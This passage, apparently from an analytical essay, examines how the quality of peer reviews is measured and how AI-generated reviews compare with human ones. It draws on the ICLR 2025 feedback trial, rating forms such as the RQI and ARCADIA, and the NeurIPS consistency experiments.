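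To test whether GPT-4 was writing much the same thing about every paper, the researchers swapped its feedback between papers. A journal paper received comments that GPT-4 had written about another paper from the same journal and category. If the comments had been generic, they would have overlapped with the human reviews about as much as before, but the overlap fell to 0.43% for the journals and 3.91% for ICLR.

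The result shows that GPT-4's feedback was not wholly interchangeable between papers. It is much weaker evidence of how many individual comments were generic, because the figures count only points that a human reviewer also made. A stock remark that no human reviewer made would have no match before or after the swap. A request for more datasets might also match only one paper if it mentions that paper's subject, even though it identifies no fault. GPT-4 was about twice as likely as the human reviewers to ask for more datasets, while the humans were nearly seven times as likely as GPT-4 to ask for ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

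Other evidence from the period is less favorable. Liang and colleagues also sent GPT-4's feedback to 308 researchers who had volunteered their own papers. About a third rated it less specific than many peer reviewers but more specific than some, 17.3% rated it about as specific as peer reviewers, and 14% rated it more specific than many. Thakkar and colleagues cite a later system that combined several models and cut the rate of generic comments from 60% with GPT-4 to 29%. So it seems quite possible for feedback to do well in the shuffling check even when half or more of its comments are generic.

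### Catalogues of lazy reviewing

Human reviewers made stock complaints long before language models did, and computational linguists have been cataloguing them since 2020. The organisers of EMNLP 2020 began with a list of eight, which had grown to 14 by ACL 2023 (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023, *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023*). The ACL Rolling Review guidelines describe 16, with a reply to each. The reply to "the method is too simple", for example, is that simple solutions are less brittle and easier to use. The reply to requests for another experiment is that one can always think of more, so reviewers should list the request as a suggestion unless they explain why the paper's claim needs it.

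According to the guidelines, such comments "may point at legitimate problems with the paper". A paper can, for example, lack novelty. The catalogue is therefore best read as a list of criticisms that reviewers tend to make without giving a reason.

Purkayastha and colleagues turned an earlier version of the catalogue into a dataset. They call the habit "lazy thinking", which they define as criticising a paper based on superficial heuristics or preconceptions instead of thorough analysis. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 suspect passages from 684 reviews, and experienced reviewers labelled 500 of them. Unjustified requests for extra experiments were the most common type, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. Most of the passages were one sentence long.

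Labelling the comments was harder than the catalogue makes it look. Two annotators using the existing guidelines reached a kappa of 0.31. They mostly agreed on which comments were unobjectionable, but not on what kind of laziness the others showed. Fuller definitions raised kappa to 0.38, and adding worked examples raised it to 0.52 on a fresh set of passages. New annotators who had not helped write the guidelines reached 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48 at the same stages.

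The annotators labeled the reviews without checking each complaint against the paper, so their labels show whether a reviewer justified a complaint. An unexplained "not novel" can count as lazy even if the paper copies earlier work. In another experiment, reviewers rewrote reviews with or without seeing these labels, and human judges found the versions written with the labels more comprehensive and actionable.

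At ACL 2023, authors could report problems with their reviews, and they flagged 12.9% of all reviews. Rogers and colleagues list the reasons, and a review could be flagged for more than one. The most frequent was the use of heuristics such as "not novel" or "too simple" (5.38% of reviews). Authors also complained of a lack of expertise (4.3%), scores that didn't match the text (3.55%), and reviews that weren't specific enough (2.16%). But authors had a stake in the outcome. According to the summary in ACL (2023), they complained most about reviews with low scores and long lists of reasons to reject, and the area chairs' comments suggested that many of the flags weren't fully justified.

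Reviewers can now have a program check for the same faults before their reviews go out. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a voluntary tool that checks a draft's list of weaknesses for specificity, actionability and ten of the catalogued heuristics. To protect confidentiality, REVAS receives only the text of the review, not the paper. It can detect when a reviewer denies a paper's novelty without citing anything, but it can't judge whether a cited work is really similar. In a first pilot, it flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and the reviews improved by REVAS's own measure after the reviewers edited them. ACL Rolling Review says that a wider evaluation is needed.

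### The ICLR 2025 trial

The best evidence on whether AI can make reviewers more specific comes from a randomised trial by Thakkar and colleagues at ICLR 2025. They split the submitted papers at random into three equal groups, and selected none of each paper's reviews for AI feedback in the first group, half in the second and all in the third.

The system looked for three kinds of comment:

- vague or generic criticisms, where it asked the reviewer to be more specific and actionable
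- questions or confusions that the paper might already resolve, where it pointed to the relevant passage
- unprofessional remarks, where it asked the reviewer to rephrase

The feedback system made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. Two copies of the model drafted feedback separately, a third merged the drafts, a fourth corrected them and removed nitpicks, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Automatic tests then blocked feedback that, for instance, merely restated what the reviewer had written. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the feedback appeared in a comment visible only to the reviewer and the conference's program chairs, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

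The researchers selected 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 of those received it. The other selected reviews received none, because the system rated 2,692 as good enough already and its feedback on 829 failed the tests.

| | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews updated | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average change in length of review | 7 words | 21 words |
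| Average length of authors' rebuttal | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of reviewer's reply | 110 words | 116 words |

The two update rates aren't quite comparable, because the 26.6% leaves out the selected reviews that received no feedback. But even if none of those reviewers had changed anything, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, more than twice the control group's, so the feedback clearly led more reviewers to revise. Those who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average and, by a language model's estimate, took up two thirds of the suggestions. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly between papers with and without reviews selected for feedback.

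Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had selected these reviews from reviewers who received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so the figure applies only to reviewers who largely followed the advice. Revised reviews also tended to be longer, and people tend to favour longer reviews even when the extra words are worthless.

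The trial did not test whether the revised criticisms were correct more often or addressed more important issues. Three of the published examples show how much this leaves unknown. In one, a reviewer objected that a paper's theorems required "interpolation", a strong assumption. When prompted to explain why that was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier works that go beyond the assumption and described what each did. This is an improvement because the authors can look up the evidence.

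Another reviewer complained that a paper on image classification neglected other visual tasks. The system suggested asking how the method might be adapted to tasks such as object detection and what challenges would arise. The reviewer copied these questions word for word. The authors now know what to discuss, but the comment would fit nearly any paper on image classification if the method's name were changed, and it still gives no reason why this paper should cover other tasks.

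In the third example, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset. The new question is more specific, and the reviewer no longer overlooks anything in the paper. But the reviewer requests an extra experiment without giving a reason, which is the most common type of lazy thinking in the dataset of Purkayastha and colleagues.

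Only one of the system's functions, pointing out misunderstandings, dealt directly with correctness. The system rarely pointed any out because the researchers had required it to be certain of an error and to quote the passage that proved it. As a result, the vast majority of its feedback concerned vagueness.

### A specific comment that was wrong

Claude Opus 4.5's mistaken objection to the paper on air pollution in China, one of the cases Kim and colleagues collected, would score well on most measures of specificity. Claude named the climate models, the pollutant, the direction of the supposed error and the projections it would distort. It also quoted the sentence describing how the authors calculated future concentrations. But it missed the eight lines elsewhere in the paper that explain their calibration.

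A quotation can prove that a paper contains something, but a reviewer has to read the whole paper to know that something is missing. AI reviewers wrongly claimed that something was missing often enough for Kim and colleagues to give the error its own category. They attribute it to the way AI reviewers handle long material. When the paper, its supplements and its code exceed what a model can hold at once, the model summarises what it has read, and details drop out.

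Some methods for producing specific comments might run the same risk. *TreeReview* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a model break reviewing into a tree of increasingly narrow questions and answer each of the narrowest from the three most relevant passages. An automated judge scored the resulting reviews about 12% higher for specificity than those of the best competing system. But an answer drawn from three passages can miss a correction described in a fourth. The model receives the whole paper only when it writes the final review, and might then catch some of these mistakes.

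The one advantage of the detail in the air-pollution comment was that it let the expert refute the comment by citing line numbers. A specific comment is easier to check than a vague one, but a reader who takes the detail as a sign of accuracy and doesn't check is worse off than one who gets an obviously empty comment.

### A general objection that is decisive

Suppose a paper presents a new chatbot, and its authors' only evidence that it beats older ones is that a language model gave its answers higher scores. A reviewer writes:

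> The only evidence for this system is scores from a language model, and the paper never checks whether those scores agree with human judgement.

The reviewer names no section or figure and proposes no remedy, and the same comment would fit every paper with the same design. Yet if the scores are unreliable, the paper has no result. ACL Rolling Review tells reviewers to watch for this fault, along with missing significance tests and claims that go beyond the sample studied. These problems are general, but they can invalidate a particular paper's conclusions.

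The substitution test would make the complaint about unchecked scores look generic if the substitute paper had the same fault, so it helps to try the comment on a paper without the fault too. The complaint makes a definite claim, because it would be false of any paper whose scores had been checked. "More baselines are needed" would still sound reasonable about a paper that already had enough.

The experts recruited by Kim and colleagues tended to discount objections that apply to nearly a whole field. One wrote that a criticism by Claude Opus 4.5 "applies to virtually all in vitro toxicology studies that inform policy" and called it more of a theoretical caveat. Another accepted Gemini 3.0 Pro's concern about the coarse resolution of climate models but said that it applied to virtually every comparable health study and that the authors had partly addressed it. Another dismissed GPT-5.2's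 complaint about a benchmark because every method tested on that benchmark had the same limitation.

A common fault can still undermine a paper. If a benchmark can't separate good methods from bad ones, a paper's claim to have beaten its rivals on it is doubtful, and so are the rivals' claims. ACL Rolling Review explicitly allows reviewers to object that a paper relies on a bad precedent. Its rule for extra experiments also works here, so an objection matters if the paper's argument depends on the point. For example, coarse climate models may be good enough for a national average but useless for a claim about one city.

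## What do the rating forms for peer reviews measure?

Judging whether a paper's argument depends on a reviewer's point takes time and expertise, so journals and researchers who want to compare hundreds of reviews usually score whole reviews on a standard form. Medical journals have used such forms since the 1980s, for instance to test whether reviewers write better reviews when they must sign them. Researchers now use these forms to compare AI reviews with human ones.

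### The Review Quality Instrument

Van Rooyen, Black and Godlee developed the Review Quality Instrument (RQI) for the *British Medical Journal* in the late 1990s. A rater reads a review and answers eight questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, reproduce the questions, which come to this:

| What the rater asks about the reviewer | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 5 |
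|---|---|---|
| Did they discuss the importance of the research question? | Not at all | Extensively |
| Did they discuss the paper's originality? | Not at all | Extensively, with references |
| Did they clearly identify strengths and weaknesses of the method? | Not at all | Comprehensively |
| Did they make specific, useful comments on the writing, tables and figures? | Not at all | Extensively |
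| Were their comments constructive? | Not at all | Very |
| Did they support their comments with examples from the paper? | None supported | All supported |
| Did they comment on the authors' interpretation of the results? | Not at all | Extensively |
| What was the tone? | Abusive | Courteous |

The overall score is the average of the first seven answers. Tone is usually scored separately, and some versions drop or replace the question about it. In the trial *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, for example, the eighth question is about the review's overall quality.

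For five of the seven questions that count, a rater gives a higher score when the reviewer has said more about a topic. The other two, on constructiveness and supporting examples, concern the quality of the comments in general. Only the question on writing and presentation calls for specific comments, and no question directly covers whether a criticism is true or whether the reviewer found the paper's most serious fault. A strict rater could argue that nobody can "identify" a weakness that a paper doesn't have, but would then have to check each weakness against the paper.

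According to *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* (Superchi, González and colleagues, 2019), four researchers and three editors developed the RQI from an earlier form, whose developers had reviewed the literature and interviewed editors. The seven researchers and editors reworded some questions after group discussions and wrote guidelines for raters. In an early test of a seven-question version, two raters reached a weighted kappa of 0.83. Weighted kappa counts a near miss, such as 3 against 4, as partial agreement.

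Later raters agreed less. Two editors using the eight-question version had kappas from 0.38 to 0.67, depending on the question. Kowalczuk and colleagues had two senior editorial staff rate 800 reviews from three journals, and their agreement was generally around 0.4 or a little higher. Reviews for a journal that published reviewers' names scored 5% higher than those for a similar journal that kept reviewers anonymous. Kowalczuk and colleagues doubt that this difference was real, because it was significant in only one rater's scores (p = 0.02, compared with p = 0.39 for the other).

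### Twenty-four forms without a definition

The RQI is better documented than most forms for assessing peer reviews. Superchi and colleagues searched for every such form used in biomedical research and found 24. None came with a definition of a good review, and the RQI was the only one whose developers had described how they made it. Ten had some published measure of reliability or validity, and only three had gone through any validation process.

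Sixteen forms gave raters no instructions for choosing a score. One of these, from the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, offered only the labels poor, fair, good and excellent. Another form's fuller instructions listed total disagreement with the editor and the other reviewers as a possible sign of an unacceptable review. A reviewer who alone noticed a fatal flaw could therefore have received the lowest mark.

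Of the eighteen forms with more than one question, eleven had a question about whether the reviewer's comments were detailed or thorough, and seven about whether the review arrived on time. Only one had a question specifically about statistics, the subject of the objection about schools. A few partly covered whether the comments were true. A form from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, for instance, had a question about whether the reviewer had commented "accurately and productively" on the authors' interpretation of their data.

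Researchers had nonetheless used five of the forms to measure results in randomised trials. If a form mainly measures thoroughness, a trial that uses it can show that training made reviews more thorough, and readers may conclude that the reviews became better at finding faults.

### ARCADIA starts from a definition

Some of the same researchers then built a new form, described in *Development of ARCADIA* (Superchi, Hren and colleagues, 2020). They first defined a good review as one that helps editors make a fair decision and authors improve their paper. They surveyed 198 editors and 248 authors, and 84% of those who answered the question accepted the definition. The sample was hardly representative, since fewer than 8% of the people invited by email completed the survey.

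The researchers collected 132 questions from the existing forms and reduced them to 17 by removing duplicates. After a pilot and discussion, they dropped two and added five. The editors and authors rated the importance of the resulting 20 items and commented on them, and a committee of five used their answers to choose the final list.

ARCADIA omits the item that its intended users rated most important when surveyed, which was whether the reviewer "knows and understands correctly the content of the manuscript". Of all the items, this one came closest to measuring whether the criticisms were true. The committee left it out because it was hard to assess: anyone using the form would need enough expertise to judge the reviewer's. That is a good practical reason if busy editors are to use the form.

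The committee also dropped thoroughness as a separate item. Respondents had said that a reviewer of a badly flawed study may need to mention only one or two faults, and they preferred a short review that "cuts straight to the critical points". The final checklist instead has an item on whether the comments are clear, with a note that they should be succinct.

However, only three of the 14 final questions concern the comments themselves. They ask whether the comments are clear, constructive and objective, with supporting evidence where appropriate. The other 11 ask whether the reviewer commented on a topic, such as the paper's contribution, its statistical methods, its limitations or the availability of its data. The rater answers each question yes or no, and can also answer "not applicable" to those 11. A reviewer who goes straight to one critical point will get a "no" on most of them, even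 though the committee had wanted to allow for short reviews.

Questions about coverage are also the easiest to automate. The sociologist Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues turned ARCADIA's topics into an algorithm for *Measuring the developmental function of peer review*, a study of reviews from 740 journals. They left out constructiveness and objectivity because both were hard to quantify. According to Physics Today's *New tool measures thoroughness of peer review reports*, the algorithm checked 1.3 million reviews for ten elements and gave each element equal weight. Pointing out a fatal flaw in the method therefore counts no more than remarking on earlier literature.

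### Reliable but not valid

A form is reliable if it gives consistent scores, for example when two people rate the same review or one person rates it twice. It is valid if the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. A form can be reliable without being valid. If raters scored reviews by word count, they would agree almost perfectly, but the scores wouldn't show which reviews were right.

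*A structured, journal-led peer-review mentoring program enhances peer review training* (Lyons-Warren, Aamodt and colleagues, 2024) reports on 42 trainee neurologists who reviewed the same paper before and after a mentoring program. The paper they reviewed compared the number of strokes at a hospital in Bangladesh before and after COVID-19 arrived. Three raters scored the reviews on an extended RQI with 14 questions and a maximum of 54 points. The raters' total scores had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, of 0.79 before the program and 0.86 after it.

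The median score rose from 26.6 to 31. Part of the gain came from structure, as more trainees opened with a summary, wrote separate comments for the editor and made a formal recommendation. Scores for backing up comments with examples rose only from 2.7 to 3.0 out of 5, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Lyons-Warren and colleagues state that the RQI measures whether a reviewer addresses a topic, not whether the comments are accurate. Suppose one trainee had called the comparison of strokes sound and another had called it hopelessly biased, in equal detail. The raters could all have agreed to give both the same mark for discussing the method, even though at least one trainee would have been wrong.

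The most direct test of a form's validity is whether its scores agree with an independent standard that people already accept (criterion validity). Superchi and colleagues found no form that had passed a full test of this kind. The closest was a preliminary check of one editor's grades against the editor-in-chief's, which shows only that the two had similar opinions.

ARCADIA has the same problem. *Measuring Review Report Quality in Health Research* (Superchi, 2020), the doctoral thesis that reports its field test, does not test criterion validity because no accepted standard exists. Superchi instead planned to see how well the checklist's scores correlated with those from other instruments, such as the RQI. That is a reasonable check, but scores from two forms could correlate very well even if neither form measures whether a review's claims are true. The thesis describes ARCADIA's measurement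 properties overall as "not entirely satisfactory". Researchers can get around the lack of a standard by planting errors in a manuscript, because they then know what a good reviewer should find.

### Scoring two reviews of the reading program

The invented paper on the reading program shows how a form can rank reviews wrongly. Suppose the paper includes a table of average scores for each of the 12 schools. One reviewer sends a general review:

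> This timely paper addresses an important question, since early reading skills affect pupils' later attainment and are a priority for schools and policymakers. The paper could explain more clearly what is new relative to earlier programs. Strengths of the method include the real-world setting and the clear outcome measure. Weaknesses include the short follow-up and the lack of stronger baselines. The authors should also report how many pupils took the test. The tables could use fuller captions, and the introduction could be tighter. The findings are promising, but the paper should draw more cautious conclusions and discuss its limitations in more depth, including how far the findings generalise. I thank the authors for their valuable work.

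Another sends a short one:

> The significance test treats the 480 pupils as independent, but the program went to whole schools. I used the averages in your table to compare the six schools that had the program with the six that didn't, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.38), so these results don't support the conclusion that the program works. Could you redo the analysis by school and revise the conclusion?

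Assume that the calculation in the short review is correct. A rater might score the reviews on the RQI as follows:

| RQI question | General review | Short review | Reason for the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 4 | 1 | Only the general review discusses it |
| Originality | 2 | 1 | The general review mentions it without references |
| Method | 4 | 2 | Several strengths and weaknesses, against one weakness |
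| Writing and tables | 3 | 1 | Only the general review discusses them |
| Constructive | 3 | 4 | The short review says exactly what to redo |
| Supporting examples | 1 | 5 | Only the short review gives any |
| Interpretation | 3 | 3 | Both comment on the conclusions |
| **Average** | **2.86** | **2.43** | |

The general review scores 0.43 points higher than the short review, although it doesn't address the paper's main result, which the short review refutes. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager, Parkin and Tamber, 2006) treats a gap of 0.4 on this form as large enough to matter to an editor.

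Another rater could put the short review ahead by giving it full marks on the four topics it addresses, which would raise its average to 3.29. But that rater would have to give a 5 for a "comprehensive" account of the method to a reviewer who mentions a single weakness. ARCADIA would probably favour the general review too. It has no official total, but in the field test Superchi calculated the percentage of applicable questions answered yes. On a plausible reading, the general review gets nine out of 14, or 64%, and the short one gets six, or 43%.

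The general review also wrongly criticizes the paper for not reporting how many pupils took the test, a number the paper already gives. On the RQI, this mistake doesn't lower the review's score and might even raise it, since it adds to the list of weaknesses. If the short review's author had miscalculated and the difference was in fact significant, its objection would be wrong, but a rater who didn't redo the calculation would still give the review 2.43.

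### AI reviews at the BMJ

This weakness matters more now that researchers use the RQI to judge AI. In September 2025, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues presented early results from one such study, *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, at a congress in Chicago. They gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same instructions for reviewing papers submitted to the BMJ. An experienced editor then scored the models' reviews and two human reviews of each paper.

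The early results cover 35 reviews of five papers, 25 by the models and ten by people. The abstract gives the scores for three questions:

| RQI question | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths and weaknesses of the method | 4.12 | 2.70 |
| Writing, organisation, tables and figures | 3.72 | 1.80 |
| Constructiveness | 4.00 | 3.00 |

All three differences were statistically significant and far larger than 0.4, but they come from five papers and one editor. The study by Kowalczuk and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on who does the rating. Alahdab and colleagues planned to cover 200 submissions to four journals, bring in a second editor and ask the papers' authors what they thought of the reviews. As of December 2026, Alahdab and colleagues don't appear to have published the full results.

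Rating more papers would make the average scores more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a higher score means the reviewer found more real faults. Suppose a model lists eight weaknesses in a paper and a human reviewer lists three. The model should score higher for identifying weaknesses if all eight are real, but it could also score higher if five are misreadings that the editor doesn't notice. The results so far are good evidence that the models covered more ground than the human reviewers and seemed more constructive to an experienced editor, but much weaker evidence that they found more genuine faults.

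In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) partly address this by comparing scores with editors' decisions at a cardiology journal. They collected 77 human and 41 AI reviews of 40 papers, half of which the journal had accepted, and rewrote all the reviews in a common format to hide stylistic clues. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, including "precision", which covered both specificity and accuracy. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4.

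However, the AI reviews' recommendations matched the journal's final decision for 67.5% of the papers, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI reviews' higher quality scores therefore didn't come with better predictions of the outcome. Those scores may still reflect real quality, because a review can help authors without predicting a decision. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the editors had presumably read their reviews before deciding. Although this form did cover accuracy, Zancanaro and colleagues didn't measure how closely the two editors' scores agreed.

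### Why measure coverage at all?

Coverage helps editors choose between papers, because they need to know whether the research question matters and whether the work is new. A reviewer who finds one error and stops leaves the editor to work out the rest. In the study by Wager and colleagues, human reviews averaged only 2.24 to 2.34 out of 5 on the RQI. Reviewers did relatively well at giving constructive advice and worst on originality, supporting evidence and the interpretation of results. Editors could use these scores to decide what to ask reviewers to add.

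Editors don't have to rely on a rating form alone to judge a review. They can also read the paper, compare several reviews and see how the authors respond, so they may discover that a criticism is false even if the review got a high score. Asking raters to check every criticism would make the forms more valid but also much slower to complete, and fewer editors would use them.

The forms also suited the human reviewers they were built for, who usually have to read a paper with some care before they can write at length about its importance, methods and conclusions. That makes coverage a reasonable sign of effort. People do write empty comments, but most of those that Purkayastha and colleagues collected were a single sentence, which would score low on a scale that gives top marks only for extensive discussion. A language model can write a full paragraph on every topic on the form within minutes,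 whether or not it has found anything wrong with the paper.

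## How far do people agree about papers and about reviews?

Zancanaro and colleagues judged AI reviewers partly by whether their recommendations matched a journal's decisions, and many other studies compare models' scores with human reviewers' scores. The value of such a match depends on how well human reviewers agree with each other, which two experiments at NeurIPS measured directly.

### Two committees for the same papers

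Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as program chairs of the 2014 conference. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* Each committee had its own reviewers and area chair, and each submission's authors answered the two sets of reviews separately. In 2021, the committees didn't know that another committee was reviewing the same paper.

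| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Total papers | 166 | 882 |

In these experiments, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. These results are compatible because they describe the same disagreements, first as a share of all the papers and then as a share of the papers one committee accepted.

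In 2021, the two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23.0%. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, for a total of 401 acceptances, which counts the 99 papers that both accepted twice. In 203 of those 401 acceptances, or 50.6%, the other committee didn't accept the paper. In 2014, the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%, and those 43 made up 49.4% of the 87 acceptances.

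The first percentage is lower because both committees rejected most papers, and every shared rejection counts as an agreement. In 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, explains that the figures 49.4% and 50.6% are easy to confuse because they appear in both years with opposite meanings. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.4% and accepted 50.6% in 2014, but rejected 50.6% and accepted 49.4% in 2021.

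If two committees each accepted 22.7% of papers at random, the average rate in 2021, they would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of the papers. Each would also reject 77.3% of the papers the other accepted. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than they would have by chance, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.345.

These figures are less exact than they look. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, so no committee decided on them. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 26.6%. The 2014 figure of one half is based on few acceptances, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that the true share of accepted papers that a second committee would also accept could be anywhere from 38% to a little over 60%. In 2021, some authors put more work into answering the committee that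 gave their paper higher scores. In 50 cases they answered only that committee, but just two of those papers were accepted, so this explains very few of the 203 disagreements.

NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers in 2021 as in 2014, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that its decisions had become more arbitrary. Huang used public review scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree at ICLR from 2017 to 2025. The estimates were between 20% and 25%, with no robust trend. The method probably understates disagreement, since it produced an estimate of 21.9% when Huang checked it against the 26.6% from NeurIPS.

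### Why committees reach different verdicts

After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and got answers about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the answers, the area chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the area chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, the area chair thought the other committee had been right.

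Their comments describe different kinds of disagreement. Often one committee felt a little more generous. In other cases, reviewers disagreed about how much a contribution was worth or how serious its limitations were. Sometimes one committee found an important problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

Suppose one committee rejects the paper on the reading program and another accepts it. Perhaps only the first noticed that the significance test treats pupils as independent. Or perhaps both noticed, but the second thought the authors could easily fix it. Or perhaps both found the paper borderline, and the second was in a better mood. The scores could be the same in all three cases, but a committee missed a substantive criticism only in the first.

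The 2021 chairs accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers under that exception. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal, and the chairs accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together.

The two committees agreed even less about which papers were outstanding. One picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special recognition and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Those choices depend partly on whether a paper would interest a broad audience, which is probably more a matter of taste than whether a proof is correct.

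Cortes and Lawrence tried to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from personal opinion. In their model, a score is the sum of three numbers:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own view of this paper

They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014. The variance was 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for the personal part. So after they corrected for leniency, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that a reviewer's colleagues didn't share.

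Cortes and Lawrence call this half of the variation in scores subjective, but the model can't distinguish a reviewer's taste from what the reviewer knows. If one of four reviewers spots a fatal error and gives a 2 while the others give a 7, the model attributes most of the gap to that reviewer's personal view, even though the 2 is the best-informed score.

### Why matching human scores is a weak standard

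If human reviewers agree so little, a model can agree with them as much as they agree with each other without being a good reviewer. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested six models on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review. Human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.264. Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, averaged 0.281 across five prompts, though it had an advantage because the researchers compared each of its scores with the closest human score.

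On a scale from 1 to 5, the best combination of model and prompt missed the average human score by 0.65 points. Giving every paper a 2.5 without reading it would have been almost as accurate, with an error of 0.68 points.

A model can appear to agree with human reviewers more than they agree with each other. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares scores for 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The researchers measured how close each human reviewer's score came to the average of the other reviewers' scores. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the human reviewers scored 0.835 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882.

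A program can come closer than human reviewers to the average of the other reviewers' scores just by avoiding extremes. Suppose three people give a paper 3, 5 and 8 out of 10. Their distances from the average of the other two are 3.5, 0.5 and 4, or about 2.7 on average. A program that gives every paper a 5 would be 1.5, 0.5 and 1 away from the same averages, or 1.0 on average. Claude did better than such a program, because its scores also separated accepted papers from rejected ones better than chance. But models do seem to avoid extremes. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), they used a narrower part of the scale than human reviewers did.

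Some models don't agree with people even as well as people agree with each other. In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's overall ratings differed from people's 1.31 times as much as people's ratings differed from each other, largely because the model's ratings were 1.46 points higher on average.

A mismatch isn't always the model's fault, though. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* also reports that human ratings distinguished the papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters, but no model's ratings did. Reviewers' ratings usually help to decide which papers become talks, so it's not surprising that they tracked the outcome. The two committees in 2021 also hardly agreed on which papers should be talks.

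Models also tend to agree with one another. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers, includes a test modelled on the NeurIPS experiments. Committees of language models were more consistent than human committees in this test, and agreement was especially high between models from the same family. Models can agree and still be wrong, because they may share blind spots. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be better, because consistent ones would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

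Human scores are also an imperfect guide to a paper's later influence. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation (0.05) between the scores of 414 accepted papers and their citations. For the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones. Hatzel and colleagues similarly found that human reviewers agreed more about rejected papers (a correlation of 0.408) than about accepted ones (0.210), though few of the rejected papers had more than one review.

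Hatzel and colleagues write, "Scores may be right for the wrong reasons". If a model rejects the paper on the reading program for having too few baselines, and a human reviewer rejects it because of the significance test, they have reached the same verdict for different reasons. Only someone who reads both reviews can tell, especially as human reviewers often raise different criticisms of the same paper.

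### Do people agree about the quality of reviews?

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, a study run at NeurIPS 2022, tested how reliable people's ratings of reviews are. Its 7,740 volunteers gave 24,638 ratings to 9,870 reviews. They included 3,429 authors, who rated reviews of their own papers; 2,395 reviewers, who rated other people's reviews of a paper they had also reviewed; 493 meta-reviewers, who oversaw the papers; and 1,423 outsiders with relevant expertise. All of them received the paper along with the review.

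They rated each review's overall quality from 1 to 7. The form describes the lowest score as suitable for "a generic review that is applicable to any paper" or a short, dismissive one. They also said how far they agreed, from −2 to 2, that the review met four criteria. The questionnaire, reproduced in the preprint of *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, explains them as follows:

- **Understanding:** the comments are detailed and specific to the paper.
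- **Coverage:** the review comments adequately on soundness, presentation and contribution, and on strengths and weaknesses.
- **Substantiation:** objective arguments are correct and grounded in the paper, and subjective ones come with reasoning.
- **Constructiveness:** critical comments come with actionable suggestions where possible, and the tone is polite.

Unlike the RQI, this form explicitly tells raters to consider whether a reviewer's arguments are correct, though only as part of one criterion.

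The researchers compared pairs of people who had rated the same two reviews, and counted a disagreement when each person scored a different review higher. They left out ties, which made up 29% of comparisons on overall quality and 37% to 40% on the four criteria. Raters disagreed in 28% to 32% of the remaining comparisons, depending on the question.

This rate is similar to the 25% to 30% that the same method gave for reviewers' scores for papers at NeurIPS 2016, so people agree about reviews roughly as much as they agree about papers. The 23% for the NeurIPS committees isn't comparable, because random decisions would disagree 35% of the time there, while random ratings would disagree half the time here.

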